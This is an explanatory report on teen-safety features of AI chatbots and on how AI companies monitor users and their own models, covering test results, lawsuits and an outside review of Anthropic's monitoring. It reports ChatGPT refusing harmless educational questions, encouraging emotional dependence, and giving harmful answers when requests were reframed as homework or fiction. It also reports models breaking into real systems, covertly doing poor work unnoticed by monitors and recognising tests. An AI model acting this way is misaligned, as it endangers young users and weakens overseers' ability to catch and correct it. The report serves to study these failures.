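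Other crisis responses got worse. In the institute's own account, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) looks at prompts that clinical reviewers thought should lead to a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers to them before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute judged necessary. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms.

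Child and adolescent psychiatrists marked 251 prompts in advance as needing a crisis resource, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). If the hotline figures cover those same prompts, the number of answers that named a hotline fell from about 83 to about 58. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

The teen mode may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals. OpenAI changes its models often, and any other change over the summer would affect the same figures. Running the prompts on adult accounts at both times would be one way to check. If referrals fell there too, the likely cause would be the underlying model.

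OpenAI disputes the finding. It told Fried that its own larger-scale data shows an increase in the hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both claims could be true. Teenagers' real messages differ from test prompts, and OpenAI could have displayed more hotlines because more teenagers were using ChatGPT. The useful figure would be the percentage of conversations needing a hotline in which ChatGPT showed one. OpenAI could publish that and explain who decided which conversations needed one.

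The institute also tested whether ChatGPT still behaved like a friend, since OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This was only one reply, but the institute found that ChatGPT's answers in the test conversations about friendship were no better overall after the launch.

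The break reminders that OpenAI had promised rarely appeared. Maxwell reports that the testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts. That count may be weak evidence of a failure, because a reminder should depend on how long someone has been chatting, and many test conversations may have been short. The timing is stronger evidence. Both reminders came in conversations of about 90 minutes, so a teenager who chats for an hour before bed might never see one.

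The homework protections were easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in a mode that guides students through a problem instead of solving it. But Fowler reports that ChatGPT offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during those hours, and a teenager could leave the mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from the prompt. OpenAI told Fried that the exit is intentional and that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. Meta and YouTube had defended their snoozable reminders in the same way. A flexible design may teach better, but a parent who turns on Study Hours could reasonably expect the mode to be harder to leave.

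Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, to avoid acting like a friend, and to help with learning instead of just doing homework. He said it behaved much as it had before on all three. The crisis figures suggest instead that referrals got worse, although the chatbot's encouragement to talk to adults did improve.

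### When do parents get an alert?

The alerts performed worst. Testers for the institute opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. For the 450 sensitive prompts that the psychiatrists had reviewed, the system sent two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. It sent no more as those conversations went on.

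The institute received four alerts in all its testing, each on an account that had built up weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the system would be weakest when a teenager first mentions suicide, which is when a parent is least likely to know already.

OpenAI says the researchers did much of this testing before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours because the company checks that it is connecting a teenager to the right adult. It says it has committed to alerting parents in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

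This is a good objection because the old accounts not only had more history than the new ones but had also been linked for longer, so a linking delay would produce the same pattern that the institute attributed to history. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still received nothing, but three hours may not be long enough when the process takes "several". Fowler says that some failures came well after that window, and if so, the delay can't explain all of them.

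Another test, a few weeks later, helps to separate the two explanations. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, set up four free accounts for 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the researchers linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day before they started. Between 13 and 16 October 2026 they asked the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

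The British and Irish parents' accounts each received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish account later received a second alert saying OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parents' accounts received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the parents' accounts received an alert about eating disorders or drugs.

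Neither explanation fully fits these results. The British and Irish accounts had at most a few days of sensitive conversations, so an alert doesn't require weeks of history. All four accounts had been linked for at least a day, so a delay of a few hours can't explain why two parents received no alert. Four accounts are too few to establish the cause. Staff may have judged similar conversations differently, the system may have worked differently in different countries, or OpenAI may have changed it since the institute's tests.

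The alerts that reached parents in this test took fifteen minutes, but some parents got no alert. That is much faster than when Common Sense Media tested an earlier version, whose alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours late.

| Test of parent alerts | Accounts | Alerts received |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | More than a dozen new linked accounts | None |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations | Four |
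| Center for Countering Digital Harm | Four accounts, linked for at least a day | Three, on two of the accounts |

### Why alerts are hard to get right

A company could avoid missing anyone by sending far more alerts, but most would be false. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 150 of them write about suicidal plans in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 135 who are in danger and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

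This is a reason to have staff review cases before they contact a parent, and to look at an account's history. Repeated signs of distress are stronger evidence than a single message, which might be a joke or a song lyric. If OpenAI does use history, it may be trying to reduce false alarms, but it hasn't told parents how many real cases it is willing to miss to do so.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested which subjects trigger an alert to parents. They covered seven areas: physical harm, pornography, violations of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. They first built test conversations by automatically and repeatedly rewriting prompts to find ones likely to get past the safeguards. Trained testers then used those prompts in the ordinary ChatGPT app, on an account set up as a child's, while watching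 the linked parent's inbox.

Physical harm produced the most alerts. Pornography and some health questions produced them intermittently, and the other four areas produced none. OpenAI had never offered alerts about fraud or malware, so it broke no promise by not sending them. But a parent who gets no alert may wrongly conclude that nothing has happened.

Ersoz and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless, educational questions that came close to a sensitive subject, and didn't notify parents of those refusals either. A 14-year-old with a biology question about drugs may then look for the answer somewhere with no safeguards. The researchers recommended safe, age-appropriate answers in place of blanket refusals, and summaries for parents that don't reveal the conversation.

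The study came out in January 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens. An automated judge did most of the grading, and people checked some of its decisions. The results are still useful because few other researchers counted unnecessary refusals, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything will get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers.

### Teenagers in the adult version

To test age prediction, the institute's researchers registered accounts as adults. Over a week, they then sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user, mentioning middle-school homework, locker combinations and starting puberty. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen mode.

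OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age. It says users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though these are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

The test therefore stopped about halfway through the period that OpenAI says it needs. The testers were also presumably adults. If the system relies on when and how people use their accounts, it may have correctly identified them as adults because they behaved like adults doing a job. In that case, the test is weaker evidence of how the system would treat a real 13-year-old.

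But OpenAI also says it chooses the safer setting when it is unsure of someone's age, and a user who keeps saying they are 13 ought to create some doubt. The user might be an adult writing a story, but wrongly putting an adult in the teen mode would do fairly little harm, since they can get out by proving their age. A real 13-year-old could spend two weeks in the adult version, which is long enough to have a harmful conversation.

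A better test would recruit real teenagers, with their parents' permission, and real adults. It would measure how many of the teenagers the system identifies, how quickly it does so, and how many adults it wrongly treats as children. OpenAI could calculate both error rates from users whose ages it has checked, though people who agree to an age check may differ from those who don't.

### How often does ChatGPT give harmful answers?

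The Center for Countering Digital Harm also graded what ChatGPT wrote to its four simulated 13-year-olds. It judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 questions that had received safe answers, often presenting the request as homework or fiction. By the end, they had obtained a harmful answer in 98 of the 120 tests (82%).

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that ChatGPT generally didn't give dangerous instructions. Much of the difference probably comes from how the center defined a harmful answer. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) explains that the center counted an answer as harmful if it contained encouragement or information that could enable the behaviour, or presented it as normal. An answer could include a warning and a crisis line and still count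 as harmful.

That is a strict standard, and some of the examples are debatable. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" note to parents after a researcher said it was a fiction exercise for homework. Teenagers do write stories about suicide, and a chatbot that refused to help with any of them would be making the kind of mistake that Ersoz and colleagues criticised. Other examples are much harder to defend. ChatGPT said it couldn't design menus around extreme calorie limits, but then produced hypothetical ones, including one for a day with no calories.

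The 82% measures how well the safeguards resist someone who is trying to defeat them, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer. The 41% doesn't measure that either, because the center chose difficult questions. The 120 tests are also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers asked the same 30 questions on every account.

The center has a stake in the results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents, and that the center says its earlier research is helping the state's case. OpenAI complained that the center doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. That would matter if someone used the figures to rank ChatGPT against its rivals, but a zero-calorie menu is unsafe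 for a 13-year-old regardless of how other products were tested.

In the center's August 2025 study, done before parental controls existed, researchers classified more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous, PBS reported. The fall to 41% may reflect a real improvement, but it may also reflect differences in the questions asked.

### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, adults as well as teenagers, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was around 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who seemed unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

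These are estimates of what people wrote, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any product with more than a billion users will have many who are suicidal. The quality of ChatGPT's answers still matters a great deal, because a failure in even one in a hundred of these conversations would affect thousands of people a week.

OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced, in real use, the share of answers in these conversations that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped with this work. They wrote ideal answers, helped define what a good answer was and graded answers from different models.

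A panel of clinicians also compared more than 1,800 answers to people in serious difficulty, and judged that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers than an older one, GPT-4o. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the figure OpenAI put first. The two results come from different sets of conversations, so they needn't match. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, which suggests that even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

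A percentage fall in failures also doesn't show how common they were to begin with. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grader approved 91% of the new model's answers, up from 77%. Failures therefore fell by about 60%, from 23 in 100 answers to nine. Nine in 100 would be alarming in ordinary use, but OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult.

OpenAI chose the clinicians, set the standard with their help and decided what to publish, so this was not an independent evaluation. But outside researchers found similar improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and that the Stanford lab's director praised the new model for recognising particular conditions and tailoring its advice to them. However, GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long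 conversation. The MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still did poorly when users felt addicted to chatbots.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm reached the opposite conclusion that autumn. It sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 was more likely to give a harmful answer and to invite the user to continue (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*).

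These results conflict less than they appear to. The Stanford psychiatrists tested whether the model could recognise that someone was unwell and respond helpfully, while the center tested whether it would give out dangerous information on request. A model can improve at the first and get worse at the second. The center published before OpenAI announced its improvements, so its test can't show whether they worked. By the autumn of 2026, according to Maxwell, ChatGPT largely avoided the follow-up questions the center had complained about, at least with teenagers.

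Long conversations remain the main worry. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months, while the center's 2026 test started a new conversation for each of its 30 questions. Tests of single answers are quick and easy to repeat, but they do not reliably predict what happens when someone returns to the same chatbot every night.

### Character.AI's ban and the sale of its chats

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, which may act as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters. The company added safety features, but in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November.

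Character.AI's ban had a clear advantage over ChatGPT's protections because if a child can't talk to a character, nobody has to detect a crisis in the conversation or decide whether to alert a parent. The audit of social media features had found something similar on TikTok, where removing messaging protected young children better than filters did. But the ban depended on identifying minors, and a teenager who lost a companion on Character.AI could look for another elsewhere.

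Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, and Character.AI says the deal would give Disney no user data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the consumer app and its data, including the chats. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

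State attorneys general say the records include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The ban stopped new conversations but didn't delete the old ones. Those chats could be very revealing because users typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

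Many users had reason to think those chats were private. When someone asked, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist that told testers, "Your privacy is my top priority." But Character.AI itself had made no such promise, and its privacy policy, which the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called "ambiguous", suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

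Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the use of Character.AI's user data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of them, though the court could still add them to its order approving a sale. By early December, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale, and the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any transfer of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

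The same court order could decide what happens to the ban. Character.AI adopted the ban as a company policy, so it may last only as long as the company does. A new owner could reverse it unless a law, a settlement or the terms of the sale prevented that, and an investor that had just paid for an app with many young users would have an obvious reason to do so.

ChatGPT's alerts have a similar problem, even though OpenAI isn't for sale. They work only if a teenager tells ChatGPT something serious, and a teenager who reads that another company's chats were put up for auction may decide not to.

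### Meta's AI characters

Meta offered AI characters on Instagram and its other apps. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passages that allowed this. That October it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics their children discussed.

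In January 2026, before it had released those controls, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covered people who had given a teenager's birthdate and people whom Meta's software classified as probably under 18. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

While it lasted, the suspension was a stronger protection than the controls Meta had planned. It applied to every teenager Meta could identify, whereas parents would have had to find and use the controls. But it left a gap, because a lonely teenager can confide in a general assistant as easily as in a character. Most of the conversations that worried the researchers took place on ChatGPT, which is also a general assistant.

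### What nobody has measured

Outsiders have answered only some of the questions Torney and Radesky raised at the launch. They have shown that the system can miss a crisis, but only OpenAI can say how often it misses one with real teenagers, or how many families have linked their accounts.

More importantly, no study has measured whether any of these features reduces harm. Every test in 2026 used simulated teenagers, because it would be unethical to send suicidal children to a chatbot to see what happens. Such tests can't measure whether a hotline number helps a real teenager or whether leaving it out hurts one.

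OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens to accounts gradually, so it could have tested the new mode by choosing at random which accounts got it first and comparing those teenagers with the ones still waiting. If 0.15% of teenagers wrote about suicidal plans in a given week and the new mode cut this to 0.12%, researchers would need about 235,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could recruit that many, but a company with more than a billion users probably could.

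Even then, such messages might become less common because fewer teenagers are suicidal, or because teenagers have learned that ChatGPT alerts their parents and have stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can't tell which from the conversations alone. It would have to ask teenagers how they were doing, outside the app and with their families' consent.

Nobody has followed up with the families who received an alert, so we don't know how many parents talked to their child, how many found help, or how many teenagers then unlinked their accounts.

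## Can an AI company be relied on to watch its own systems for danger?

AI companies can be only partly relied on to watch their own systems for danger. In the two best-known cases, a teenager's suicide in California and a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI's software reportedly detected signs of danger, but nobody told the family or the police. AI companies also monitor their own models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. In October 2026, outside evaluators who reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

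### How a monitoring system works

A system that watches users for danger usually has four steps:

1. A classifier, which is software trained to sort text into categories, scores each conversation and flags any that score above a set threshold.
2. A member of staff reads the flagged conversation.
3. The reviewer applies a rule about what is serious enough to act on.
4. Someone acts, for example by closing the account, contacting a parent or calling the police.

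OpenAI's self-harm alerts follow this pattern. When there are signs of "acute distress", OpenAI sends the parent an email, a text message and a phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

A company may advertise a good classifier, but the classifier is only the first step, and the whole system can be much less reliable than any one of its steps. If each of four steps handles 90% of dangerous cases correctly, and the failures are unrelated, help arrives in about 66% of those cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

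### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, 100 are dangerous and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore see about 111 false alarms for each dangerous conversation flagged.

This happens even with a fairly good classifier because danger is rare. In the earlier example of teenagers with linked accounts, danger was 15 times as common, so there were only about seven false alarms for each true one.

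Accuracy figures can hide the problem. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of news coverage from 2025, mentions a claim that OpenAI's moderation software detects harmful content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example above, software that never flagged anything would be more accurate than that, because it would be right about 99.99% of conversations.

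Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. If they pass on 95% of the dangerous conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, they will report about 86 true cases and 200 false ones. Even after careful review, most of the company's warnings to parents or police will be about somebody who isn't in danger.

The company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then it misses more real cases. The invented figures below show what might happen to the same million conversations at three thresholds if each review takes five minutes.

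| Threshold | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 98 | 2 | 49,995 | 4,174 |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 841 |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 60 | 40 | 500 | 47 |

If the company moves from the medium threshold to the high one, it saves almost 800 hours of staff time and misses 30 more dangerous conversations. The company benefits from the saving, while the misses harm the people in danger and anyone they might hurt. A low threshold also harms users, because strangers read thousands of harmless private conversations. An engineer can't calculate the correct threshold, because it depends on how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm, which the company currently decides for itself.

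### The Raine lawsuit

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that their son's decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

According to the suit, as reported by Tech Policy Press, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The system gave 181 of those messages a confidence score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%.

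These figures come from the family's lawyers, not from a court's findings. If they are right, the classifier's threshold was not the main problem. A 90% threshold would have removed 94% of the flags, but the remaining 23 would have been more than enough to bring Raine to a reviewer's attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. That fits the family's account, because software can score messages without anybody looking at the scores.

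The family also accuses OpenAI of weakening its safeguards on purpose. They allege that its guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, the family amended their complaint to accuse the company of "intentional misconduct", a more serious charge than the original "reckless indifference". OpenAI could have had a good motive for such a change, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. But continuing the conversation also makes the later steps of monitoring more important.

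OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

OpenAI's figure and the family's could both be true. If so, ChatGPT kept giving Raine the same kind of advice after that advice had plainly failed to get him help. A system that counted earlier referrals could have treated the tenth one as a reason to involve a person. It is hard to know whether that would have saved him, especially given his history of suicidal thoughts.

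OpenAI introduced staff-reviewed alerts for parents a month after the family sued. It said it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but that this was better than staying silent. It also said it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent. These changes add the steps that were missing from Raine's case, although the alerts reach only families with linked accounts and some failed in outside tests.

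### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, five students and a teacher. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

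OpenAI has confirmed that its systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and that it banned the account. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports OpenAI's statement that it considered referring the account to the police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a news story reposted on a Maryland government site.

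ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police. The company decided the suspect's conversations didn't show an "imminent and credible risk".

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, claiming that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning a mass attack, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Families began filing suits in an American federal court on 29 April. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports a claim that the company was negligent because it didn't report an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Newsday adds that the claims include wrongful death and product liability.

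There were seven suits in April, and survivors filed another 30 around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). In the newer suits, they accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety. OpenAI told OPB it would continue to engage with the legal process in good faith.

The first two steps worked in this case. The software flagged the account, and people at OpenAI considered what to do about it. The dispute is about the rule and the action.

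A rule that requires an imminent risk is poorly suited to somebody who plans violence over a long period. OpenAI closed the account about eight months before the attack, so even staff who understood the conversations perfectly might have correctly decided that nothing was about to happen. A rule that required only a credible risk would have caught more cases like this one, but the police would also have received many more reports about people who never hurt anyone.

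The ban was also a weak remedy. *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes, mentions an allegation that Van Rootselaar got back into ChatGPT and had further conversations about gun violence. If that is true, the ban did little to stop her. Even if a ban keeps a company from hosting dangerous conversations, it doesn't protect other people from the user.

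In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI could have warned the police in June 2025, but nobody can know what they would have done. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that year and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

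In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for teenagers with linked accounts who are banned over violent activity. The alerts are an improvement because a ban now triggers a warning to someone who can act, but they don't cover adults.

Lawsuits like these could make the company pay for some of the cases it misses. Futurism, a technology news site, cites a report that OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for AI-related attacks that kill or injure at least 100 people. As described, the bill wouldn't have protected the company from liability for an attack of Tumbler Ridge's size.

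### The privacy objection

Not everyone wants AI companies to watch more closely or to call the police more often. Citing users' privacy, OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, according to Briefly. The suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe has also said that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, eWeek reports.

The numbers support this objection. About 1.2 million OpenAI users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company had reported one in a hundred of them, police forces around the world would have received about 12,000 reports a week. Many officers aren't trained to help a suicidal person, and a visit from the police could frighten someone who had only wanted to talk. People who expected such a visit might stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

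Privacy was a weaker reason for OpenAI to stay silent in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had already intruded on the user's privacy by examining the account. After closing the account, the company had only to decide whether to share what it knew.

The objection also saves the company money, because a firm that reads fewer conversations needs fewer reviewers. The objection may still be right, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the principle or the savings decided the matter. Futurism points out that AI companies have no agreed threshold for reporting a user, and that it remains unclear how OpenAI judges imminent risk. OpenAI could publish its rule and the number of accounts it reviewed, banned and reported each year without making anyone's conversations public.

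### Watching the models

AI companies increasingly let their models work on their own, for example by writing and running code inside the company. They watch these models for misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model might hide what it is doing or secretly do bad work.

The monitoring steps are similar, but another AI model often reads the text because there is far too much of it for people. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes two main kinds of protection for the company's internal use of Claude. Asynchronous monitoring checks the model's work afterwards. Other measures block an action before it happens or confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Checking afterwards is cheaper and doesn't slow the work down, but it detects irreversible harm too late to prevent it.

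Monitoring also has to cover the right places. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

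Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Preparing for the outside review therefore helped expose the gap before the reviewers had read the material.

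The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a Claude model might miss the problems in another Claude model's work that its developers would most want to know about.

A company also can't detect dangers while its monitoring is switched off. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report also disclosed that for 11 months the company's classifiers for biological weapons were not running on 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic revised its February verdict downwards as a result. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, also lists a disclosure that agents worked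 unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

Gaps like these matter more than small improvements in a classifier. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous behaviour it sees, but sees only half the transcripts, will catch 45% of the total. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these gaps, which is how outsiders know about them. OpenAI deserves similar credit for reporting in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly failed to notice when one of its models covertly did poor work.

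### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. On 20 October, METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

METR's reviewers saw the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. They based their review, which they called relatively lightweight, only on that document. They therefore judged Anthropic's argument on evidence Anthropic had selected and did not inspect the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they made only small changes after its feedback, none of which altered their conclusions.

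Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they relied mainly on a different reason. They placed most weight on the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe, and less on training having given the models good aims or on safeguards that would stop them.

This makes the good news temporary, because good safeguards might continue to work on a more capable model, but limits on ability offer no protection once a model exceeds them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, already gave some sign of this. That section concerned a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

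The October reviewers called the misalignment section "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low, but they weren't confident that the section's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic described catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Its reassurance depended largely on a separate claim that such severe misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in actual use.

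After reading the unpublished examples, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the safeguards, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. But when a company decides which failures to publish, readers can't assume that the published ones are typical.

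### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic accepts that outsiders need to see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's review, it said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access and that METR would publish the results. The October reviewers had started under the earlier arrangement and didn't have that access.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. This could address the main weakness of the October review, because evaluators who can search the evidence themselves don't have to rely on examples the company chose.

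The first results show that the public still has to take a lot on trust. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it didn't want to help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and other outside experts can't check whether they would interpret it as METR did.

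## When do firms build remedies that work, and when do they not?

Firms tend to build remedies that work when they must pay for the harm a bad remedy leaves behind and outsiders can measure that harm. American banks that had to prove a disputed cash withdrawal was genuine suffered less fraud than European banks that could leave the proof to the customer. American chemical companies that promised to pollute less, but faced no penalty for breaking the promise, cut their pollution no faster than companies that had promised nothing.

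AI companies fall somewhere between these cases. They face serious lawsuits, but the harm is often hard to prove and the companies hold most of the records.

### A worked example

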